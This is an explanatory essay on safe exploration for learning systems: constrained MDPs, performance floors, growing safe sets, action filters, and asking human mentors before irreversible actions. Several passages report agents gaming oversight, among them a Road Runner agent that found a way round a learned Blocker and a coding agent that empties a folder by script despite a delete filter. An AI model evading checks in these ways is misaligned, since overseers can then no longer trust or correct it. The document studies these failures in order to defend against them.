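Some simulator errors are obvious as soon as the robot starts work. The more dangerous ones make a bad policy look good, and training tends to produce policies that exploit them. Suppose a simulator understates how far blood glucose falls after a large dose. A policy trained in it will give too many large doses, and a test in the same simulator will show good results. An average error, such as the one Wang and colleagues reported for their simulator, is a poor measure of accuracy at doses that are rare in the records. It would be better to test the policy in an independent simulator, or against real outcomes that weren't used to build the first one.

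Simulators also leave out harm to people they don't model. A drone simulator with no pedestrians will show no injuries, however often the drone falls. Human reactions are hard to model too, which is Cursor's reason for training on real users.

Engineers can narrow the gap between the simulator and the real system by measuring the real system more closely, or by training across many versions of the simulator with different friction, lighting and delays. Training across versions protects against errors in the quantities they thought to vary. Simulation can make a live trial much smaller without eliminating it. Behdin and colleagues cite a grasping system that needed 5,000 real attempts instead of 580,000.

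Language-model agents act on software, and Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLaaS*, a proposal for training agents while customers use them, that realistic copies of complex environments become prohibitively expensive. This is a problem for group-relative training, which needs an environment that the trainer can reset between attempts. On a live server, each attempt starts from whatever state the previous one left. A trainer can still choose a less realistic copy, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it banned internet access in frontier training.

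### Whether a released system should keep learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They restrict the claim to "measurable deployment", where the agent cannot practically reach the best possible policy but still receives a reward signal that people can trust. A program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn. For systems in measurable deployment, they give four reasons why a fixed policy goes out of date:

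- The agent's own actions change its environment. A recommender alters its users' tastes, and a ride-matching system moves the drivers it will later have to match.
- The environment changes for other reasons, such as seasons, markets, regulation and worn machinery.
- People change what they want from the system, for example when a company's priorities shift or a new safety rule applies.
- Situations arise that no finite training period covered, including rare disasters that the agent treats as impossible.

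Behdin and colleagues take their commercial evidence from Cursor and Lyft. Cursor Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reported that it made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, Lyft introduced a matching system that updates itself from the results of its matches. The company credited it with millions of additional rides and over $30 million in additional revenue a year. These results show that continual learning can work at scale. But the figures they cite don't compare a system that kept learning with the same system frozen after equally good training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from continued learning.

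The paper's experiment compares continued learning with frozen policies on a toy problem. An agent had to swing a pendulum upright while simulated rust made its joint stiffer. One version learned throughout 250,000 steps. The other used frozen copies of the learner's policy, saved every 30,000 steps. On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies eventually did as well as the learner. On the rusting one, they fell behind because they had not learned to push hard enough. The result held across 30 runs, although the researchers say that tuning the learning rate might reduce the difference. Failed swings caused no harm, so the experiment doesn't account for the damage bad trial actions can do.

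Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about language models in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*. They object that developers throw away almost everything a model encounters in use. In their method, the model writes down lessons from its interactions, and the trainer then teaches it to act on those lessons without having them in its context. The method needs no numerical reward and worked over successive rounds, but they tested it only on two text games.

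Fallah and colleagues trained a small model to follow its instructions while an adaptive attacker tried to make it break them. The attacker cut the untrained model's success rate from 54% to 27%, and the best form of continued training raised it to 75%. This is a strong result for learning during use, based on a test of 100 scenarios. But even with the best method, performance on earlier scenarios fell by about 4 percentage points as the model learned later ones, and training collapsed when the system reused old attempts for too many updates.

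These failures support the case for freezing a policy after testing. An approval is informative only if the policy that passed the tests is the one that runs. Testers can record a fixed policy's failures and estimate how often they occur before anyone relies on it. If a new version is released every two hours, 84 newer versions will have gone out by the time a week-long test of one version finishes. Barrington also objects to learning after release because some of the inferior actions a system tries could be catastrophic, and because its developers have less control over the data it learns from. He cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned racist language from the public.

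Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. They advise companies to keep a fallback policy ready and to test continually. They accept that periodic retraining is a form of adaptation, but object that people decide when it happens, when the agent could decide for itself. For a hospital, relying on people is an advantage, because someone has to decide that a new version is good enough for patients and can be asked to explain that decision.

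Drift means a policy will need updating, but it doesn't justify giving users untested updates. A deployer can keep the policy fixed between releases, retrain it on new records and test each version before switching. This works when the world changes more slowly than the deployer can test. It is too slow against an attacker who adapts within hours, because delaying an update then also exposes people to harm.

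Freezing a policy can also make the next version harder to evaluate. If the approved policy always takes the same action in a given situation, its logs won't contain the results of other actions that a successor might take. The deployer may therefore want to keep a small amount of randomness in the choice between actions already known to be acceptable.

The condition about trustworthy rewards also excludes systems whose rewards are measured accurately but omit harm to third parties. Click rates and revenue, for example, may not change when a trial action harms a third party, and if they don't, a system that keeps learning from them won't learn to avoid the action.

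### Whether the information is worth the risk

Suppose a company has not been able to answer a question using records and simulation. It could run 1,000 live trials, each of which costs $0.02 because the trial action is on average slightly worse than the usual one. There is a 20% chance that the trials reveal a better policy, worth an extra $0.01 on each of a million later decisions.

cost = 1,000 × 0.02 = $20

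expected gain = 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $2,000

The trial looks like an excellent bargain. Now add a 1-in-10,000 chance, in each trial, of an accident that costs $100,000:

expected accident cost = 1,000 × (1/10,000) × 100,000 = $10,000

The total expected cost is now $10,020, and the trial loses $8,020 on average. The trial would break even if the chance of an accident were about 1 in 50,000 per trial.

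The company would probably never notice its mistake, because the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 trials is only about 9.5%, and without an accident the trials would look like a success. But 1,000 trials without an accident would not show that the risk was acceptable, since a risk as high as 3 in 1,000 per trial is still consistent with that result at the usual 95% level. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000 trials without an accident. The company therefore needs evidence about severe accidents from another source, such as engineering analysis, or a limit that makes them impossible.

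Records and simulation can change both the expected gain from trials and their expected cost. If old logs had already reduced the chance of finding a better policy from 20% to 0.2%, the expected gain would be $20, and the trials would not be worth running even with no risk of accidents. If simulation identified the dangerous actions and the company removed them, the $10,000 expected cost of accidents might mostly disappear. Running fewer trials also reduces the cost. Each trial costs $10.02 including the accident risk, so 100 cost about $1,000, which is worthwhile if they would be as informative as 1,000, but they may not be. When success is a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, even 1,000 trials give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to detect an improvement of one point.

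The gain and the loss may also fall on different people. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the accident cost, its expected loss from accidents is $1,000. If it also receives the whole gain, it can expect to make $980 from a trial with an expected net loss of $8,020 for everyone combined.

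## Setting limits on what may be tried

In the example of the 1,000 live trials, rare accidents turned a gain into a loss. A party that still wants to run such trials can limit what the agent does. It can cap the average cost, set a minimum for total performance, restrict the agent to behaviour that is safe according to a model, or filter the agent's actions before they take effect. Each limit has a mathematical guarantee that holds only if someone has supplied the right information.

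### A cap on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) scores harm separately from success. Each action earns a reward and may also incur a cost, such as 1 for every collision. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard form:

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected total reward in an episode under policy π, J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. Under this rule, a policy whose expected cost is above d is unacceptable, however high its expected reward. If harm and success were combined into a single score, a large enough reward could make up for any amount of harm.

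The limit applies to an average. Suppose the cost is 1 for each hour a patient's glucose is below 70 mg/dL, and the limit d is 0.1 per patient. This allows ten low hours among 100 patients. Ten patients could have one low hour each, or one patient could have all ten. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) objects to summed costs because a good moment can compensate for a bad one, so the limit does not protect every state the agent passes through.

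A policy can also meet the limit at the end of training after breaking it for most of the way. Many methods maximise

J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

and adjust the penalty λ as they go. The penalty rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Nobody knows the right value of λ in advance, and the algorithm learns that λ is too low only when the agent exceeds the limit. The cost therefore tends to swing above and below d before it settles.

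Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that the existing guarantees for these methods let a violation in one round cancel against an unusually safe round. There are two ways to add up violations, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes:

with cancellation: Σ (C_k − d)

without cancellation: Σ max(0, C_k − d)

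C_k is the cost in round k. Suppose the limit is 10 low hours per 100 patients, and the first 100 patients have 18 while the next 100 have 2. The total with cancellation is zero, and the total without it is 8. The second group's good results do not help the first group. Müller and colleagues designed a method for which the total without cancellation provably grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The average overshoot per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing.

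Some researchers still report the more forgiving figure. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) lets undershoots offset overshoots in a total for the whole run. That total was about 1,207 in the hardest test, so the overshoots alone came to at least that much. The agent's best reward in that test was 0.021 out of a possible 1.

Recent benchmarks show that a deployer who sees only a method's final results can miss large violations during training. *CRAX* (2026) measures the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the cost budget. On a task called Humanoid Velocity, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the limit while learning, although all of them met it at the end. P3O had the best average learning efficiency, but it also had the most violations on seven of the eight tasks, and its average overshoot on Humanoid Velocity was larger than the entire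 budget.

*CSPO* (2026) reports how often training rounds exceed the limit and how long the agent takes to recover. Its method did well on both measures, but the violation frequency excludes the first 30% of training. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms in a simulator, but a live trial should also count violations during that period because people are exposed to them.

An algorithm can violate safety limits because it underestimates the cost of some actions and then favours them. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) presents MICE, a method that adds an extra cost based on a memory of past experience. The paper reports no violations at any point in training on one set of simulated robot tasks. When the researchers used a fixed extra cost instead, violations were more frequent with a value of 5 than with 3, so a larger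 safety margin did not reliably make the agent safer.

Claims that safe reinforcement learning improves performance need checking. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate earlier studies and found that some had favoured the safe method, for example by giving it easier starting conditions or tuning only its settings. Once the team corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

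An algorithm can avoid constraint violations if somebody gives it a safe policy to start from. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) describes one that estimates every policy's cost pessimistically. At first the estimates are so poor that no policy appears safe, so the algorithm runs the one it was given. It starts looking for more reward only after several episodes, when it can admit policies close to that one. If the supplied policy is unsafe, costs above the limit will appear in the logs before the agent has tried anything of its own.

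### A floor under total performance

A company may have no list of harms but know how well its present method works. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a web company that wants to test new page designs but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. Their rule is:

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every round t

Here μ(s) is the average reward of the action chosen in round s, μ₀ is the average reward of the baseline policy, and α is the allowance, here 0.1. The difference between the two sides is the budget for trials. A baseline round adds αμ₀ to the budget, and a trial that yields no reward subtracts (1 − α)μ₀.

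Suppose the baseline earns 1 per round, the company has already run it for 1,000 rounds, and total earnings must stay at or above 90% of what the baseline would have earned. The budget for trials is then 1,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 100. A trial that earns nothing uses up 0.9, so the company can run at most 111 of them. At that point it has earned 1,000 against a floor of 0.9 × 1,111 = 999.9, and one more would take it below the floor. If each trial earned 0.8, the same budget would allow 1,000 of them, and trials that earned 0.9 or more would not reduce it at all.

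Nobody knows in advance what a trial will earn. Conservative UCB, the algorithm in *Conservative Bandits*, uses the upper confidence bound method to pick the most promising action. Before taking that action, it calculates the budget using a pessimistic estimate of every reward, and if the result is negative, it takes the baseline action instead. An untried action counts as earning nothing, so with a 10% allowance and a known baseline, the company must take the baseline action for nine rounds before its first trial. Trials can become more frequent as results come in and the pessimistic estimates rise.

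Total performance stays above the floor in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, where the company chooses δ. This limit adds some regret, and the bound on the extra regret is proportional to K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of alternatives. Halving the allowance α roughly doubles this bound. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In their simulations, Conservative UCB with a 10% allowance eventually did nearly as well as the unrestricted method.

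The guarantee assumes that the average rewards do not change and that the baseline figure is right. A company can learn this figure during the trial with little extra loss of reward, but if it supplies the figure itself, any error changes the floor in proportion. If the baseline really earns 1 and the company enters 0.8, the floor drops from 0.9 to 0.72, and the trial may lose 28% of the baseline reward instead of 10%. The error would be visible in the logs, because baseline rounds would keep earning more than the figure the company entered.

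The rule is harder to apply when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once, because the agent's own trial may have left it in a bad situation. A patient whose glucose has dropped after a trial dose will do worse on the usual doses than a patient who received them all along.

The floor also applies to everyone's combined results. In a hospital, the 111 worthless trials could be 111 patients whose treatment fails, offset by the good results of 1,000 earlier patients. The budget never expires, so after 100,000 baseline rounds the rule would allow 11,111 failures in a row. The logs would show a positive budget alongside a long run of very bad results. A deployer can prevent this by counting only recent rounds, or by setting a separate floor for each ward or group of patients.

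### A safe set that grows

The limits described so far let the agent offset bad results with good ones. Another approach restricts the agent to behaviour that is safe on every plausible view of the evidence, and widens the permitted range as evidence builds up. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced an influential version, SafeOpt, in 2015. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error band for each setting, and permits a setting only if the worst value in the band is acceptable.

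Suppose clinicians know that two units of insulin an hour are safe for a certain kind of patient, and the lowest plausible glucose reading after that dose is 100 mg/dL. They also assume that each further unit lowers the reading by at most 15. The agent may then try four units, because the reading should fall no lower than 100 − 2 × 15 = 70. If trials at four units show that the reading stays above 85, the agent may also try five. But if each further unit can actually lower glucose by 25, the first dose of four units may take a patient to 50, a severe low. The agent would have followed its rule, but the clinicians' assumed maximum of 15 would have been too low.

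SafeOpt and its successors work for policies with a few adjustable numbers. ActSafe, the method that As and colleagues developed, extends the idea to neural networks. It learns a model of how the system responds and keeps track of every version of the model that fits the data. In its practical form:

safe set = all policies π for which the highest J_c(π, f) among plausible models f is at most d

If three plausible models predict costs of 12, 18 and 27 for a policy and the limit is 25, the agent may not try the policy because one prediction exceeds the limit, even though the average is 19. Within the safe set, the agent first tries the policies the model is most uncertain about, because their results enlarge the set most. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to earning reward.

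In theory, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit d in every episode, including the first. The proof needs a starting set of safe policies, a known cost function, limits on how sharply costs and the system's responses can change, and error bands that contain the true values. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so the cost of a single episode can exceed d.

As and colleagues tested ActSafe on two simple balancing tasks, using Gaussian process models close to those in its theory. The agent explored for ten episodes and incurred no safety cost. A version that used the model's average prediction instead of the worst plausible one was unsafe. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

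The other tests used Safety-Gym, in which a simulated robot navigates around hazards using camera images. The limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe broke this limit much less than the methods it was compared with, and only once on three harder tasks. But an agent could incur a cost of 25 in every episode and still meet the limit, so one violation does not mean one contact with a hazard.

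The team also allowed a warm-up without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, because a network with random starting weights has not yet learned to act safely. The warm-up lasted 200,000 steps, which was only 4% of training but amounts to 200 full episodes. In a live system, somebody would have to supervise those episodes or replace them with simulation. The team tested the second option by training the agent in one simulated setting and then changing its motors and the friction of the floor. Without the pessimistic estimates and an optimiser designed to respect the limit, the agent did not always stay safe after the change.

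The practical version only approximates the theory because it measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks, which can all be wrong in the same way. An operator can check for this by comparing each logged result with the range the model predicted. If 20% of results fall outside a range that should contain 95% of them, the safe set is too large and should shrink. The set can also fail by never growing, in which case people bear the burden of a trial from which nobody learns anything.

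When a deployer tightens the limit, the number of violations can go up even if the agent is no more dangerous than before. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a narrower safe set led to more violations during training.

### A filter on each action

A filter checks actions one at a time. In Hamilton and colleagues' terms, shielding removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices beforehand, while run-time assurance lets the agent choose and replaces an unsafe choice before it takes effect. Run-time assurance usually follows one of two rules:

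switching: take the agent's action if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise take the action of a backup controller

minimal change: take the safe action closest to the one the agent chose

Suppose a dosing system selects nine units, but the safety filter calculates that the patient can safely have at most four. One rule is to hand the decision to a backup controller, which might give two. Another is to give the patient four. A human can also make the decision.

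The filter must keep the patient in states from which some available action can still prevent harm. Checking only her current glucose reading isn't enough, because insulin keeps working after the dose. A patient with a reading of 90 may already be certain to fall below 70 even if the system gives no more insulin. Engineers can define these states in advance or have the filter simulate what would happen if the backup controller took over.

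If the model of the system is right and the patient starts in such a state, the filter keeps every state safe. This is much stronger than a guarantee about the average, but it depends heavily on the backup. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues criticise methods that assume an emergency stop is always available. They worked with a simulated drone, which crashes if it does nothing. They trained a separate safety policy in simulation and switched to it whenever its estimated chance of avoiding failure became too low. This kept mistakes to a minimum, but they had no proof that there would be none.

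The agent can also come to rely on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with several kinds of filter, tested them with the filter on and off, and concluded that training with run-time assurance always carries a risk of dependence. Part of the problem is how actions are recorded. If the agent asks for nine units, the filter gives four and the patient does well, a badly written program will record that nine units worked. The logs should therefore contain both the action the agent chose and the one that took effect. If rewards stay high but the filter intervenes as often as it did at the start, the agent has probably not learned to behave safely by itself. A filter can also make exploration arbitrarily bad, according to As and colleagues, because the actions that take effect may not be the ones that would teach the agent most.

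A list of forbidden actions fails when an unlisted action has the same effect. A filter that stops a coding agent from using the delete command will not stop it from running a script that empties the same folder. The filter's logs would show no blocked actions even though the files were gone, so a log with no blocked actions may mean that the agent behaved well or that the list is incomplete.

### Small trials on a running cooling plant

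Google set simple limits on the settings it tried on real cooling equipment. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an effort to cool a server floor more cheaply by adjusting the fans and water valves of several dozen cooling units. The team had plenty of logs, but the existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that the logs held little data on other settings, so the team tried some.

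Every 30 seconds, the program moved each control by a small random amount:

u(t + 1) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u(t) + v)), with v drawn evenly from −Δ to Δ

The engineers took the permitted range, from u_min to u_max, from historical data. The maximum step Δ was meant to protect the equipment from the wear that large changes can cause. It also slows the trial down. Suppose a fan may run at 40% to 80% of full speed and can change by at most two percentage points at a time. It needs at least ten minutes to cross the range, which gives operators time to notice a problem.

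Three hours of these trials produced a better model than a week of ordinary logs, though the logs held 56 times as much data. The team ran the plant for about a day with a controller based on each model and compared costs at times when temperature and pressure were close to target. The average cost was 110 for the controller based on trials and 118 for the one based on logs. A third controller, trained on three hours of data from always choosing what looked best, averaged 140. The ranking was the same at higher and lower water temperatures and server loads.

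The new controller cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 6% compared with Google's existing controllers when given the same targets, and by about 9% when it directly controlled the temperature in front of the servers. The team compared one day of the new system with a week of the old one, and said that precise figures would require longer tests.

The rule limited the controls but not the temperatures. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points. This matters because a range that is safe for each control may not be safe for all of them together. If every fan ran at its minimum and every valve was nearly closed, each control would be within its limit, but the servers could overheat. Independent random steps make that combination unlikely but not impossible.

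Researchers had already worked on this weakness. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) tested a method on a model of data-centre fans and water flow. The method starts from a known safe action and calculates how far the controls can move together from it, given the possible error in the model. According to *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), more recent work on buildings and industrial plants adds explicit constraints, removes unsafe actions beforehand and checks that a policy's behaviour makes physical sense.

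Google was in an unusually good position to run this trial because it supplied the safe range, ran the plant and would have had to replace any damaged servers itself.

### Who supplies the limits

In most deployments the inputs come from several parties. In the hospital, they might be divided like this:

| Input | Which limits need it | Usual supplier | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost function and limit | Average cap; safe set | The vendor writes the function; the hospital should approve the limit | The function counts low readings but not how long they last |
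| Baseline and its average result | Performance floor | The hospital, from current practice | The figure comes from a year with healthier patients |
| Starting safe policy | Safe set; average cap with no violations | The vendor, or the hospital if it is existing practice | The policy is safe for adults, and the ward admits a child |
| Model of how patients respond | Safe set; filter | The vendor, often using hospital records | The model understates the effect of a large dose |
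| Forbidden actions | Filter | The vendor; the hospital and the ward team can add to them | The list caps each dose but not the day's total |
| Backup controller | Filter | The vendor or the hospital | The backup needs a sensor that has failed |

The party that supplied any of these inputs is responsible for errors in it, even though the agent chose the dose. The vendor is at fault if its model understates the effect of insulin, and the hospital is at fault if it raises a cap that the vendor had set correctly. They can both be at fault, for example when the hospital hands over faulty records and the vendor builds a model without checking them. The parties should therefore record who set each value, when, and on what evidence, before the first trial action.

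When people set limits, the hardest mistake to find is a harm they left out. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists what counts as a violation in the tasks it takes from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of test environments. The robot commits a violation only if it touches or moves a hazard, leaves a safe region or goes too fast.

The same can happen on a hospital ward. Insulin lowers potassium in the blood as well as glucose, and low potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. If the cost function covers only glucose, a dosing policy could cause dangerous potassium levels while the average cost stayed low, the safe set kept growing and the filter let the doses through. The agent's own logs would show only success, so the hospital has to compare them with other sources, such as laboratory results, incident reports and complaints. Third parties appear in none of the hospital's records, so the hospital also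 needs a way for outsiders to report harm.

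## Asking a human before an irreversible action

Caps, floors and filters protect people only from harms that somebody foresaw. An agent that may be facing a danger nobody foresaw can defer to a mentor, meaning a trusted human or a policy already known to be safe. Deferring matters most before an irreversible action, which causes a loss that no later action can undo.

### What exploration does when mistakes are permanent

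Most guarantees of low regret assume that an agent can recover from every mistake. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows why with two possible worlds. In one, action a earns 1 every round, while action b leads to a trap, a state in which the agent earns 0 forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, so every algorithm does very badly in at least one of them.

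Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by resetting the agent after each episode, which is possible in a simulator but not with a patient. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to satisfy this second kind of guarantee in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate:

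V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0, with probability 1

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the future reward that the agent can expect from its own policy, and V*(h) is the most that any policy could expect from the same position. Past losses do not count, so an agent in a trap is optimal if nothing better is possible from there. The theorem is:

*If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, and the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then for any event E, with probability 1, E happens or becomes inaccessible.*

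E could be the agent's destruction or the loss of a company's only backup. The agent's destruction becomes inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally destroy itself.

The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying every course of action. Suppose it stopped trying one of them. Another possible environment is identical up to that point, but one more try there would bring maximal reward forever. The agent must become optimal in that environment too, so it cannot stop trying. If each try has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that limit is 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000.

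The theorem applies over unlimited time to agents that rule out no computable environment, so it does not imply that a dosing system that explores for a month is bound to fail. But it does show that a buyer should not want a promise of eventual optimality in every environment.

An agent can also decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. The other either earns 0 forever or earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. An agent that weighs these possibilities by their probability should try the second action at the start, which raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5 it could get from the first action, so it should stop. It may then miss the better action forever, and a mentor who knows more could reduce that loss.

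### When the agent asks

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and what its advisor would do. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis rules out the advisor taking that action in the current situation. If one does, the agent lets the advisor act instead and learns from the choice. Suppose a dosing system plans to give six units, but under one remaining hypothesis clinicians would never give that dose to this kind of patient. The system asks a clinician to choose the dose, and if the clinician gives six units, the system discards that hypothesis.

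*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst plausible case. An agent that is 95% pessimistic takes its most probable models of the world until their combined probability exceeds 95%. It then compares policies by the lowest value any of these models predicts, and chooses the policy for which that value is highest. For example, an agent whose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% uses the first three. If those models predict values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for a new dose, and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for the usual dose, the agent chooses the usual dose because its lowest value is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the new one.

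This agent decides whether to ask by drawing one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculating how well the mentor would do. It asks if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst case by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst case is zero. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the random amount is between 0 and 2, the agent asks 15% of the time. The agent may therefore ask because the mentor could do better, even when it sees no danger.

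Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score the agent by its chance of getting through every round:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Each μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in one round, given that none has happened yet. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe each hour has about a 0.016% chance of avoiding it for a year. The agent learns to imitate the mentor by asking for help in randomly chosen rounds. It also asks whenever it is considering an action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation.

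### What the theory guarantees

All three approaches guarantee that the agent will need less help over time. The guarantee for Kosoy's agent depends on how far ahead the agent plans, and the trainer has to fix this horizon in advance. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the bound on total regret is 1,000 times larger, but the bound on the number of questions is only 10 times larger. The proof requires finite lists of hypotheses, states and actions.

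Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of asking goes to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen class, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will very probably never be the first to cause that event. If nobody has ever erased the company's only backup, the agent probably won't erase it either, even if nobody told it not to. But the required calculations are intractable in general. The level of pessimism also matters. In the example with four models, the agent ignores any danger that only the 2% model predicts.

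Plaut and colleagues first prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, then in some cases it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never fails. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and knowing the right answer in one doesn't help the agent in the others. An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most of them.

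They then show that the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. Its total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, then goes to zero, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on that share shrinks like:

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

T is the number of rounds and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. After a million rounds, this factor is 0.1 when n is 1 and 0.95 when n is 70. GLUCOSE uses more than 70 measurements, so the theorem guarantees almost no reduction in how often its clinicians are asked, unless a few features capture what matters. The theorem gives only an upper limit, and a real system might ask much less often.

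The comparison also uses the same sequence of situations for the agent and the mentor, so it leaves out damage the agent does by making later situations worse. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues asked, as an open problem, whether an agent with only one attempt could learn to act well when effects are irreversible while needing less and less help.

In a small experiment, Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee, an agent that is more likely to ask its mentor for help when it expects to learn more from the answer, on a ten-by-ten grid with permanent traps. The mentor knew to avoid the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than both its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. It has no overall guarantee of safety, because it can walk into a trap when it acts on what it has learned, which may be wrong.

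### What the mentor has to know

Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action. Cohen and Hutter's mentor need not be skilled, as long as the possible mentors the agent considers include one that matches the real mentor. But if the mentor causes a disaster even once, the lack of a precedent no longer keeps the agent from causing the same disaster.

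Plaut and colleagues also allow an imperfect mentor, but suggest that it may be better to abandon a high-stakes application if nobody available is almost always safe. Their proof assumes that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here x and x′ are two situations, m(x) is the mentor's action in x, and L limits how quickly safety can change. Suppose two servers look identical to an agent, but one holds the only copy of the customer records. The mentor's permission to wipe the other server could then mislead the agent into wiping the one with the records.

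In all three theories the mentor chooses the action. When a product asks for approval, the agent usually proposes an action and a person accepts or refuses it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter would prefer to let a mentor block actions if the mentor could reliably recognise the risky ones. They doubt that a mentor could do this in complex environments, where a person might fail to recognise the danger in a sequence of actions they would never take themselves.

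A proof about the actions a person would take herself doesn't cover the actions she would approve when an agent proposes them. For example, an administrator who repairs a backup job herself will probably make a small, familiar change, but she may approve an agent's 40-line script that also changes which folder a nightly clean-up empties.

### Replacing the overseer with a learned blocker

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested human blocking on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). The catastrophes they defined were moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

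For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The team set it to block even doubtful actions, since a missed catastrophe was worse than an unnecessary block.

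The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one that the team had trained to seek out catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths still occurred, but the rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker had failed. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled training frames. After retraining, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The Blocker had worked well early in training,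 so a short test would have missed the failure.

Penalties without blocking did not stop the catastrophes. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten while it was still learning, apparently because it kept forgetting what it had learned. When the agent stopped learning and always took its most probable action, it attempted no catastrophic actions. A deployed system therefore needs its blocker for as long as it keeps learning.

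Saunders and colleagues estimate the human work as:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

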